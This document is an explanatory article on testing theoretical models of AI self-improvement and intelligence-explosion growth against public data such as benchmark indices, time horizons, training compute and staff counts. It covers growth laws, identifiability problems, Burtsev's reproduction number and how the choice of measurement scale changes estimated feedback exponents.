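# Testing theoretical models of AI capability growth against public data

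## What the models claim and what it means to test them

Economists and computer scientists have written mathematical models of how artificial intelligence (AI) might speed up its own development. The models share a feedback loop: AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research or do it faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called its possible outcome an "intelligence explosion". Recent models express the loop in equations whose parameters determine whether progress fades, continues at a steady pace or accelerates. Testing a model means checking its equations against public data that bear on those parameters, such as the test scores of AI systems, the computing power used to train them and the number of people their developers employ. This is harder than fitting a curve to test scores, because quite different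 mechanisms can produce the same curve.

The most disputed claim is self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this term for the case in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The condition about outside inputs matters because AI progress can also speed up when companies hire more people and buy more chips, which requires no feedback loop.

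### The growth law and its three regimes

The simplest model has one equation. Write I for the capability of the best AI systems and t for time:

dI/dt = a·I^p

Here dI/dt is the rate at which capability grows, a is a positive constant that sets the time scale, and p is the feedback exponent, which determines how strongly current capability affects further growth. The exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input when other inputs stay fixed. If p = 1.5, a system that is 1 per cent more capable improves about 1.5 per cent faster.

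Suppose capability starts at 1 and a is 1 per year, so growth starts at the same speed whatever the exponent. The three regimes then look like this.

| Exponent | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 23 months | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.8 | 9.9, 14.1 and 19.9 months |
| p = 1 | 1.28 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.8 | 8.3 months each |
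| p = 1.5 | 1.31 | 4 | 16 | 576 | 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 months |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. When p is below 1, doublings take longer and longer, so growth continues but eventually falls behind any exponential. When p equals 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and in the example capability has no finite value at 24 months. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general bound. If growth is at least a·I^p with p above 1, capability blows up no later than I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p−1)), and if p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, it does not blow up. At three months, the first column of values, the three curves are so close that an observer would have to measure capability to within about one per cent to tell them apart.

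Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite, and treats the date of this finite-time singularity as a sign that the model must stop describing reality at some earlier point. Before that point, the model may still describe a wide range of capabilities well. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that growth in finite systems usually meets friction and bends into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where that friction would set in for AI research.

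Ord also shows that growth can accelerate without leading to a singularity, a possibility the power law obscures. If it always takes at least some minimum time for one AI system to produce a working successor, capability can outgrow every exponential and yet remain finite at every date. One of his examples is a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third. If that pattern continued, the series would accelerate for ever without reaching infinity. Data could therefore show a rising growth rate, but not a singularity.

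### The research model behind the exponent

The growth law leaves open where p comes from. Most current work derives it from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

A stands for software quality, or how much the algorithms, data and training methods get out of given hardware. E is effective research labour, the total research work done by people and AI systems. The exponent λ describes how much progress increases with extra labour. If λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles progress; if λ = 0.7, it increases progress by only 62 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the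 growth rate of A equals E^λ·A^(−β), which is the form in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), apart from a constant. If β = 1 and E is constant, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

As long as people do the research, steady progress needs a growing staff. If research labour grows at a constant percentage rate, software quality eventually grows λ/β times as fast, a ratio called r, the returns to research effort. With r = 1.5 and labour growing by 10 per cent a year, software improves by 15 per cent a year. With only human researchers, progress slows once the staff stops growing, however large r is.

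Full automation changes that. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·(kA)^λ = c·A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

which is the growth law again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, in other words when r is above 1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies research output by 2^λ through the larger workforce and divides the growth rate by 2^β through harder problems, and r records which effect wins. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere: with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 the exponent is 1.5 and λ/β is 2.)

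The weak step is E = kA. It follows arithmetically if the software gains reduce the compute needed to run existing systems. If the gains instead reduce the compute needed for training, the same chips yield a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Their equation also leaves out limits on data and on compute for experiments.

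Before full automation, r alone doesn't determine whether growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, that the product of the return to research r, the elasticity of research effort E with respect to AI capability, and the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency A must exceed 1. Under full automation with E proportional to A, the last two multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r above 1. While people still do much of the work, the product can be below 1 even if r is well above 1. A lack of acceleration today is therefore not evidence against the claim that full automation would cause acceleration.

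### Why the speed matters

Estimates of r remain uncertain, but one set of values shows how quickly progress could accelerate. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages over three subfields of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the growth rate would rise tenfold in about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

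The dates are sensitive to how the initial doubling time is defined. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, solve the same equation exactly and find that its solution reaches infinity after 19.00 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but after 16.65 months if "4.5 months" expresses the initial growth rate. A λ of 1.40 is also rather odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, while λ is at most 1 in Ord's statement of the Jones model.

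Safeguards take calendar time. A six-month safety review spans half a year of progress at today's pace, but five years' worth at ten times that pace. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, that people would have very little time to notice problems and react, and that AI systems may have to take on part of the safety work. Chan and colleagues add that speed does not help attackers and defenders equally. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture each vaccine dose and bring it to a patient. In cyber defence the two sides might keep pace, and AI could also speed up safety research. The danger of a given acceleration therefore depends on what else it speeds up, but anyone planning safeguards would first want to know whether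 an acceleration is coming and how steep it would be.

### Four activities that are easy to confuse

In a paper, "compared the model with data" can mean any of four things. An example from outside AI helps distinguish them. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recall, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola (the growth law with p = 2) to two thousand years of world population data and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026.

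Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that it agrees with measured quantities. Von Foerster and his co-authors calibrated the hyperbola by choosing the date and scale that fit the historical figures. Calibration can't count against a model, because it returns the best available parameters even when the equation is wrong. Chan and colleagues derived their figure of 17 months from this kind of calibration, so it depends on the equation and the inputs being right.

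Checking the fit means measuring how far a model's curve lies from the data used to calibrate it. A poor fit is a strong reason to doubt the model, but a close fit supports it only weakly, because a flexible curve will follow almost any smooth series and several different curves may follow the same series equally well.

Checking a model against data that were not used to fit it is a harder test. The population hyperbola fails badly on the figures after 1960. It has the world's population growing about elevenfold in the twelve months to 7 October 2026. We cannot tell from this failure which part was wrong. Perhaps p was never 2, or perhaps something changed after 1960. A curve can also forecast well for years even though the mechanism behind it is mistaken.

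To test a claim about the mechanism of growth, such as "the growth rate rises as capability rises, with staff and compute fixed", a researcher derives something that should be visible if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false, and states beforehand which result would count against it. Jafari and colleagues propose measuring the slope of log dI/dt against log I, which equals p. This claim is hard to test because staff and compute have both changed. According to Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. In his model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without altering whether improvements amplify each other, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may grow too slowly at first to stand out. The slope of a benchmark curve alone could therefore suggest self-amplification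 that isn't there or fail to reveal it when it is.

A test may also produce a null result, meaning there is no significant sign of the effect being tested. The effect may be absent, or the data may be too few or too noisy to reveal it.

### What the public can measure

Researchers cannot measure I, A or E directly, so they replace each with a proxy, a data series they can measure.

There are two common measures of capability. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon at that rate succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per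 model. With either measure, the answer can depend on the window, which is the range of dates included in the analysis. For example, Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measures one outside input, and staff counts measure another. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of training compute for the largest runs at about fourfold a year over the last decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, with the caution that a company's headcount is not its number of researchers.

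Developers' reports are the main source on how far automation has gone. Anthropic says that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026, and OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Such figures measure activity. Li and colleagues note that the OpenAI figure is not an estimate of effective research labour or of r. An agent that runs for a day may make much less progress than a researcher makes in a day, or it may make more.

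### From equation to verdict

Getting from one of these equations to a judgement on it takes nine steps.

1. Derive a prediction that the data could contradict, and write out the auxiliary assumptions, the claims outside the hypothesis that the prediction needs.
2. Choose a proxy and its scale. A series that grows exponentially turns into a straight line when one takes its logarithm, so the scale can create or remove an apparent acceleration.
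3. Choose the window and the family of curves.
4. Estimate the parameters, and with them the strength of the feedback.
5. Where a forecast model also contains its authors' judgement, find out how much of the forecast comes from the data and how much from the judgement.
6. Work out how much data it would take to detect an acceleration of a given size.
7. Decide when a null result counts against the hypothesis and when it only reflects thin data.
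8. Fix the decision rule. It draws on all the earlier choices, which is why it comes so late, but it has to be in writing before anyone looks at the data that will decide the matter.
9. Give the verdict, and say which questions the public data cannot settle.

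## Deriving a prediction that the data could contradict

If a capability index quadruples in twelve months and quadruples again in the next six, AI systems may have begun to speed up AI research, or developers may have hired people and bought chips at an increasing rate. Either explanation can produce the same curve, so researchers cannot tell them apart by testing a prediction about the curve alone.

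### Two models with the same curve

To see this, add outside inputs to the growth law:

dI/dt = S·I^p

S combines staff and compute in one number that starts at 1, and time is in years. If p is 1.5 in a model with feedback and the developers add no staff or chips, S stays at 1 and capability reaches 4 after 12 months and 16 after 18. In a model without feedback, p is 0, so better AI systems do not speed up research and capability rises by S units a year. If the developers in this model raise their inputs along the path S = (1 − t/2)^−3, an eightfold increase after 12 months and a 64-fold increase after 18, capability equals (1 − t/2)^−2 at every moment, as in the model with feedback.

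Other exponents work too. The table shows the inputs that would produce this same curve.

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability I, in every case | 1 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 |
| Inputs S needed if p = 0 | 1 | 2.37 | 8 | 64 |
| Inputs S needed if p = 0.5 | 1 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 |
| Inputs S needed if p = 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| Inputs S needed if p = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
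| Inputs S needed if p = 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The general rule is S = I^(1.5−p). With p = 2, the developers could even cut their inputs by three quarters over 18 months without changing the curve.

An observer who recorded capability every second, without error, would therefore learn nothing about p. The parameter is not identifiable from these data, meaning that no quantity of them could distinguish between its possible values. More test scores would not help, but staff numbers and chip purchases for the same 12 months would show whether inputs had risen eightfold, doubled or stayed flat.

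Even a measured input series may not be enough to identify a model's parameters. In the Jones model, the growth rate of software quality A is E^λ·A^(−β), where E is research labour. If labour and software quality have each grown at a constant percentage rate, the gain from extra labour has exactly offset the growing difficulty of the problems, and every pair of λ and β with the right ratio fits the record equally well.

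Ho and Whitfill (2025) face this problem in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. They estimate that since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending has grown at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7), its staff at 0.85 (a factor of 2.3) and the training efficiency of language models at 1.1 (a factor of 3). They give compute about two thirds of the weight, so the combined inputs grew at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a λ/β of roughly 0.96, but these figures do not determine λ or β separately.

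The forecast depends heavily on the separate values of λ and β. With Chan and colleagues' values, the growth rate takes about 17 months to rise tenfold after full automation. Halving both values leaves the fit to a past of steady growth unchanged, but the tenfold rise then takes about 32 months, given the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

The input series have gaps as well. Ho and Whitfill also tried counting papers on language processing, but that count leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models commonly use residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers of the network), an idea that owes much to computer vision. Figures from a single company leave out what it learns from universities. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than companies' have, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimated returns.

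The remedy is to find or create cases where inputs and capability do not move together. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They concede that some questions would need a training run at the scale of the largest models, which few organisations can afford.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

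Burtsev breaks the feedback into quantities that researchers could in principle measure one by one. His capability variable x is based on cost: it is the average logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at a fixed quality. If every task costs half as much as before, x has risen by 0.69. The other symbols are:

- a, the recursive gain: the proportional increase in research productivity per unit of x, provided nothing further down the line gets in the way. (This is not the constant a of the growth law.)
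- χ, the operational closure: the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment and reaches a successor system.
- σ, the frontier hardness: the proportional fall in the productivity of direct improvement per unit of x, as further progress gets harder.
- v, the current speed of progress: the rise in x per year.
- τ, the delay between an improvement and the extra research productivity it brings.

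A company can have a high χ while people still assess and integrate AI-generated work, provided they do so efficiently. A fully automated workflow has a low χ if most of its output fails its tests.

The reproduction number is R = χa/σ. To see why it matters, suppose a lucky discovery puts developers a small distance ξ ahead of the path they would otherwise have followed. They now meet the harder problems sooner, which shrinks the lead at the rate vσ. They also have better AI systems for research, which widen the lead at the rate vχa once the delay has passed:

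dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vχa·ξ(t−τ)

The lead grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1, much as an epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. If there is no delay and the coefficients are constant, the model reduces to the growth law for I = e^x, with p = 1 + χa − σ. R then corresponds to the returns ratio λ/β.

How fast the lead grows is a separate matter. Inserting ξ = e^(st) into the equation gives s + vσ = vχa·e^(−sτ). When s is small, e^(−sτ) is close to 1 − sτ, and solving for s gives the approximate amplification rate

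s ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

If vσ = 0.5 a year, R = 1.2 and τ = 0.5 years, the numerator is 0.1 and the denominator 1.3, so s is about 0.08 a year and the lead doubles in about nine years. The speed of progress v follows the same formula, so it would also rise by about 8 per cent a year. A rise that small is easy to miss or to attribute to the wrong cause. With R at exactly 1, v would still rise by 8 per cent a year if developers expanded their baseline research effort by 10 per cent a year, and the leading developers have been adding staff much faster than that.

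Self-amplification therefore does not require fast growth, and fast growth is not sufficient evidence of it either. Suppose research runs ten times as fast, so that vσ is 5 a year, but R is only 0.9. Progress starts out ten times as fast as before, yet a lead now halves in about four and a half years. The extra speed does not stop the lead from shrinking, because v multiplies the damping and the feedback equally.

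Even when R is above 1, faster research can only raise the amplification rate toward a limit of ln R/τ, where τ is the delay. With R = 1.2 and a half-year delay, the limit is 0.36 a year, so a lead takes at least 1.9 years to double however many chips the developers buy, unless they shorten the delay.

Feedback can bring dates forward substantially even when R is below 1. In Burtsev's simulations, a system without feedback takes 24 years to reach a threshold representing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and 96 years to reach one representing superintelligence. With a = 0.5, R stays below 1 throughout, and the system takes 21.4 and 74.1 years. With a = 3, the system reaches the AGI threshold after 12.9 years. R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before then. Progress faster than a no-feedback forecast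 is therefore not evidence that R exceeds 1. Burtsev chose these parameter values to show different regimes, not as estimates.

The result also depends on which developers' research the test includes. If two developers each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and improvements at either one add 0.4 at the other, the pair has an R of 1.1. A test that used only one company's internal records would then find damping, even though the industry as a whole is amplifying improvements.

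Burtsev acknowledges that existing data do not separate a, χ and σ. He proposes measuring, over several development cycles, how much a given improvement in AI research capability raises later research productivity and how quickly problems get harder. If successive improvements of the same size become more effective at producing the next one, that would suggest self-amplification.

### Why infinity is a poor observable

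"Capability becomes infinite in finite time" looks like a bold prediction, but every measurement is finite, so no observation could confirm it. If the calculated date passes uneventfully, a defender can blame the constants and calculate a new one. The prediction also depends on a detail that has little to do with whether progress accelerates, as Li and colleagues show by adding a deployment delay to the fully automated Jones model. An improvement now adds to the research workforce only after a fixed time D:

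dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t−D))^λ

For example, let β = 1, λ = 2 and the constants c and k be 1, so that r is 2, and let A start at 1. Without a delay, A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose deployment takes a year and A was 1 throughout the year before the start. During the first year the workforce still reflects that old value, so A rises at a constant rate from 1 to 2. During the second year the workforce reflects A's first-year values, which lie between 1 and 2, and A rises to 4.3. It reaches 13 after three years and 78 after four.

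A never becomes infinite, because growth in each year depends only on values from the year before, and those are finite. This holds for every r and every fixed delay, even one day. Growth is still faster than exponential. In the example, A multiplies by 2.0, 2.2, 3.1 and 5.9 in successive years. In the long run, when r is above 1, the logarithm of A multiplies by about r in each period of length D. For r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, Li and colleagues calculate that log A doubles about every 6.37 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, a system a million times as good as the first would be followed about 6.37 months later by one a trillion times as good as the first.

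A delay can also hide the acceleration for a while. In the example, the growth rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent a year during the first year and does not exceed its starting value until the third. An observer with one year of data would report a slowdown in a system with r = 2. The dip comes partly from the assumption that capability was constant before the start, but any test should allow for the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. The theorem does not cover systems in which some of the feedback acts immediately.

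Ord calls growth singular if it leads to a singularity, and merely super-exponential if it is faster than exponential but does not. For a general law dA/dt = f(A), the time capability takes to grow from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. The integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.1 but infinite for f(A) = A·log A, where capability grows as an exponential of an exponential.

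Data from a limited range cannot reliably distinguish these cases. The elasticity of A·log A is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.1 when A is about 22,000. A researcher who measured growth around that level would find the same elasticity as for A^1.1, although only A^1.1 leads to a singularity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how f behaves at all higher levels, where nobody has measurements. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the law, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

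A more useful quantity to watch is the generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop takes. Ord proves that, if improvement comes in discrete rounds, a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

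Doubling time can't be used in place of generation time. Suppose each round takes a month, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from a month to two weeks to one week, and it approaches zero if the pattern continues. Yet the generation time is still a month, and there is no singularity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, since training runs and other steps need some minimum time. On the path he considers plausible, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, speeds up as generation times shrink, settles into a faster exponential once they reach their minimum, and finally levels off. The acceleration is temporary on this path, so a test that covered only the years after it would find steady growth. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers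 to report their generation times.

### The parts of a usable prediction

A claim about growth rates over a limited period avoids the problem with infinity, but data can contradict it only if it is specific enough. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that once AI systems can fully automate AI research and development, software progress alone could plausibly bring faster and faster advances, even with hardware held constant. This claim is only partly specific. It states a condition and holds one input fixed, but "could plausibly" is compatible with every outcome, and the claim doesn't specify the size of the acceleration.

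With the values from Chan and colleagues, the prediction becomes specific enough for data to contradict. Once AI systems do all of a developer's AI research, and as long as the developer's stock of chips stays the same, the compute needed to train a model to a fixed test score will halve in 4.5 months, then again in 3.4 months, and again in 2.6 months. If all three halvings took 4.5 months, the data would contradict the prediction.

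This prediction is about the compute needed to reach a given score, which is measurable, whereas "capability" could mean many things. Any statement of the prediction should include the doubtful auxiliary assumption that cheaper training yields proportionally more research labour.

The prediction also needs a direction and a size. "Progress will accelerate" fits both the 8 per cent a year of the Burtsev example and a tenfold rise in 17 months. The two cases call for very different safeguards. They also take very different amounts of data to detect, as Li and colleagues work out for an idealised observer.

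A prediction should specify a date or a condition so that its test cannot be postponed indefinitely. The halving times above apply only once research is fully automated, which has not happened yet, so they cannot be tested today. A prediction that can be tested now would have to concern partly automated research and name two dates between which the growth rate should rise. It should also allow for the delay before improvements feed back into research.

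Finally, real companies keep adding the staff and training compute that Cunningham and colleagues hold constant in their definition. Anyone making a prediction for current data therefore has to state how much of the observed growth they will attribute to the added staff and compute, and what growth should remain after subtracting it.

Whether the model predicts acceleration at all can depend on which inputs are on the list. Ho and Whitfill use papers as the input and get central estimates of λ/β above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Those estimates would mean acceleration if research effort grew in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But if the compute available for experiments stays constant and has two thirds of the weight in research, extra AI labour has only a third of the effect, which cuts each estimate to a third of its value and puts them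 all below 1. A forecaster who predicts acceleration "with hardware fixed" should therefore say whether that includes the chips used for experiments.

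## Choosing a public measurement and its scale

Every public series that could serve as a proxy for capability, staff or compute has defects. The unit also matters for capability, because the same test results can give a feedback exponent above 1 in one unit and below 1 in another.

### The candidates

| Series | What it measures | Who publishes it, and how often | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
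| Score on one benchmark | Share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves | Benchmark makers and AI developers, with most new models | Stops at 100 per cent, often within a few years |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Performance across many benchmarks, as one number | Epoch AI, with periodic updates | Arbitrary zero and unit |
| Time horizon | Length of task a model completes at a stated success rate | METR, when it evaluates a model | Too few long tasks to measure the best models |
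| Loss | How badly a model predicts text it has not seen | Developers and academics, irregularly | Loosely related to useful work |
| Revenue | What customers pay for AI | Companies and the press, irregularly | Also depends on prices and competition |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in a model's final training run | Epoch AI, mostly as estimates, when models appear | Leaves out experiments |
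| Chips | Number or total capacity of AI chips | Chip makers each quarter; outside estimates | Includes chips that serve customers |
| Power | Electricity available to data centres | Operators and outside estimators, irregularly | Newer chips do more work per watt |
| Staff | Employees of AI developers | Companies and outside estimators, irregularly | Not all employees do research |

The input series rarely measure research alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, while the other 90 per cent went into experiments. A test that used training compute as its input would miss most of that effort, and if a company moved chips from a final run to experiments, the series would show falling inputs. Counting all chips avoids this problem but includes those used to serve customers. Cunningham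 and colleagues list no data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems that do research, although one would expect this input to grow fastest as AI systems take over the work.

Using revenue to measure capability creates a different problem, because revenue also pays for chips and staff. A jump in revenue can therefore cause faster progress as well as result from it, and the test would confuse an input to the growth equation with its output.

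Loss fits the theory better, because researchers can use it to measure efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple version uses the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as that level. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. A doubling of efficiency always means half the training compute. But a gain at GPT-2's small scale may not carry over to today's largest models, and a model that predicts text well is not necessarily good at research.

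### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks into one index

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a longer series has to combine several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind ECI. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

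score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and one model scores 88 per cent on the easier benchmark and 50 per cent on the harder one. Its capability is then 1 unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and equal to the harder one's, so the two difficulties are 1 unit apart. If a second model is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73 per cent, its capability is 0.5 units above that benchmark's difficulty and therefore 1.5 units above the easier one's.

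In practice the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues estimated all the numbers together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit does not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rises roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

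The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling all of these numbers and halving the slopes. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index (ECI), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and it may revisit these anchors. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves and recommends comparing models, or comparing the slope of one period with that of another.

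The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. This works fairly well on average, but Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If all developers moved their effort from images to programming, the index could rise or fall depending on how many benchmarks of each kind it contained.

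The S-shaped curve is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and it predicted the scores about equally well. On the S-curve, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 95, but on the straight line it represents about three times as large a gain. The distance between two models is therefore somewhat uncertain. The uncertainty should be small for models with mid-range scores on several benchmarks, and larger for models with scores near 0 or 100 per cent.

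The benchmarks' weighting is partly arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence. To test how much the selection matters, the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the fit 100 times. The yearly rise stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 per cent of these fits. The trend is fairly robust to the choice among the benchmarks Epoch AI collected, but this check cannot cover skills that none of them measure.

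### How the scale changes the exponent

The feedback exponent at any moment is the slope of log I′ against log I, where I′ is the speed at which capability rises. If I″ is the rate at which that speed itself changes, the slope equals

p = I·I″/(I′)²

Adding a constant b to the proxy changes I but not I′ or I″, so it changes p. If x grows exponentially at the rate g, then x′ = gx and x″ = g²x, which gives p = 1. For x + b the result is

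p = (x + b)·g²x/(gx)² = 1 + b/x

Here is a series that doubles every year, with two shifted versions of it:

| | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| p for x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| p for x + 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| x − 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| p for x − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

An analyst with the series x + 1 would conclude that growth is faster than exponential, and one with x − 0.5 would conclude that it is slower. Both exponents approach 1 as x grows, but a test has to use today's values.

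With ECI the effect can be very large because its zero is far from current models' scores. Suppose the index rises from 130 to 145 and the yearly gain doubles over that range. The exponent is then log 2/log(145/130), or 6.3. If Epoch AI had chosen anchors 100 points lower, the index would have risen from 30 to 45 and the exponent would be 1.7. With anchors 120 points lower, it would be 0.76. All three versions are based on the same test results, but only the last gives an exponent below 1.

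If ECI rises in a straight line, I″ is zero and p is 0. On the scale exp(ECI), the same record is exponential and p is 1. Both descriptions are correct, so a value of p means little without its unit. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute (hardware and algorithmic efficiency combined) will bring linear or exponential growth in capability, and the choice of unit affects the answer. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If that continued, capability would grow linearly in ECI units and exponentially in exp(ECI).

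The time horizon behaves much like an exponential of the index. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

and found that it explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With the horizon in minutes, it gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. A steady rise of 0.55 units a year in C therefore corresponds to a horizon that multiplies by about 7.6 every year. Hours have a natural zero, which ECI points lack. But nobody has shown that going from 1 hour to 2 is as large a step for AI research as going from 100 hours to 200.

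Some conclusions survive a change of scale. If a researcher replaces I by a power of it, J = I^q with q above 0, the new exponent is

p_J = 1 + (p − 1)/q

An exponent of 1.5 becomes 1.25 if q is 2, and 2 if q is 0.5. An exponent above 1 changes in size but stays above 1. Moving the zero of ECI multiplies exp(ECI) by a constant, which leaves p unchanged. Changing the unit of ECI raises exp(ECI) to a power, which preserves the sign of p − 1. In the example of the doubled yearly gain, exp(ECI) gives a p of 1.05, and a series that doubles every 5 ECI points gives 1.33. On any such scale, p exceeds 1 exactly when the yearly gain in ECI is rising, so a researcher can test directly whether the gain is rising.

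The sign of p − 1 still depends on using an exponential scale. Theory supports that choice because the growing quantity in the Jones model is software efficiency, which has a natural zero. To convert capability into efficiency, Ho and colleagues compared models trained with the same recipe and estimated k, the rise in C per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models was k = 0.168. At fixed compute, C rose by about 0.297 units a year, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Their range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because k is so uncertain. If k is constant, a wrong value only raises the efficiency series to some power, which distorts the size of p − 1 but not its sign. If k changes as algorithms improve, the sign could be wrong too.

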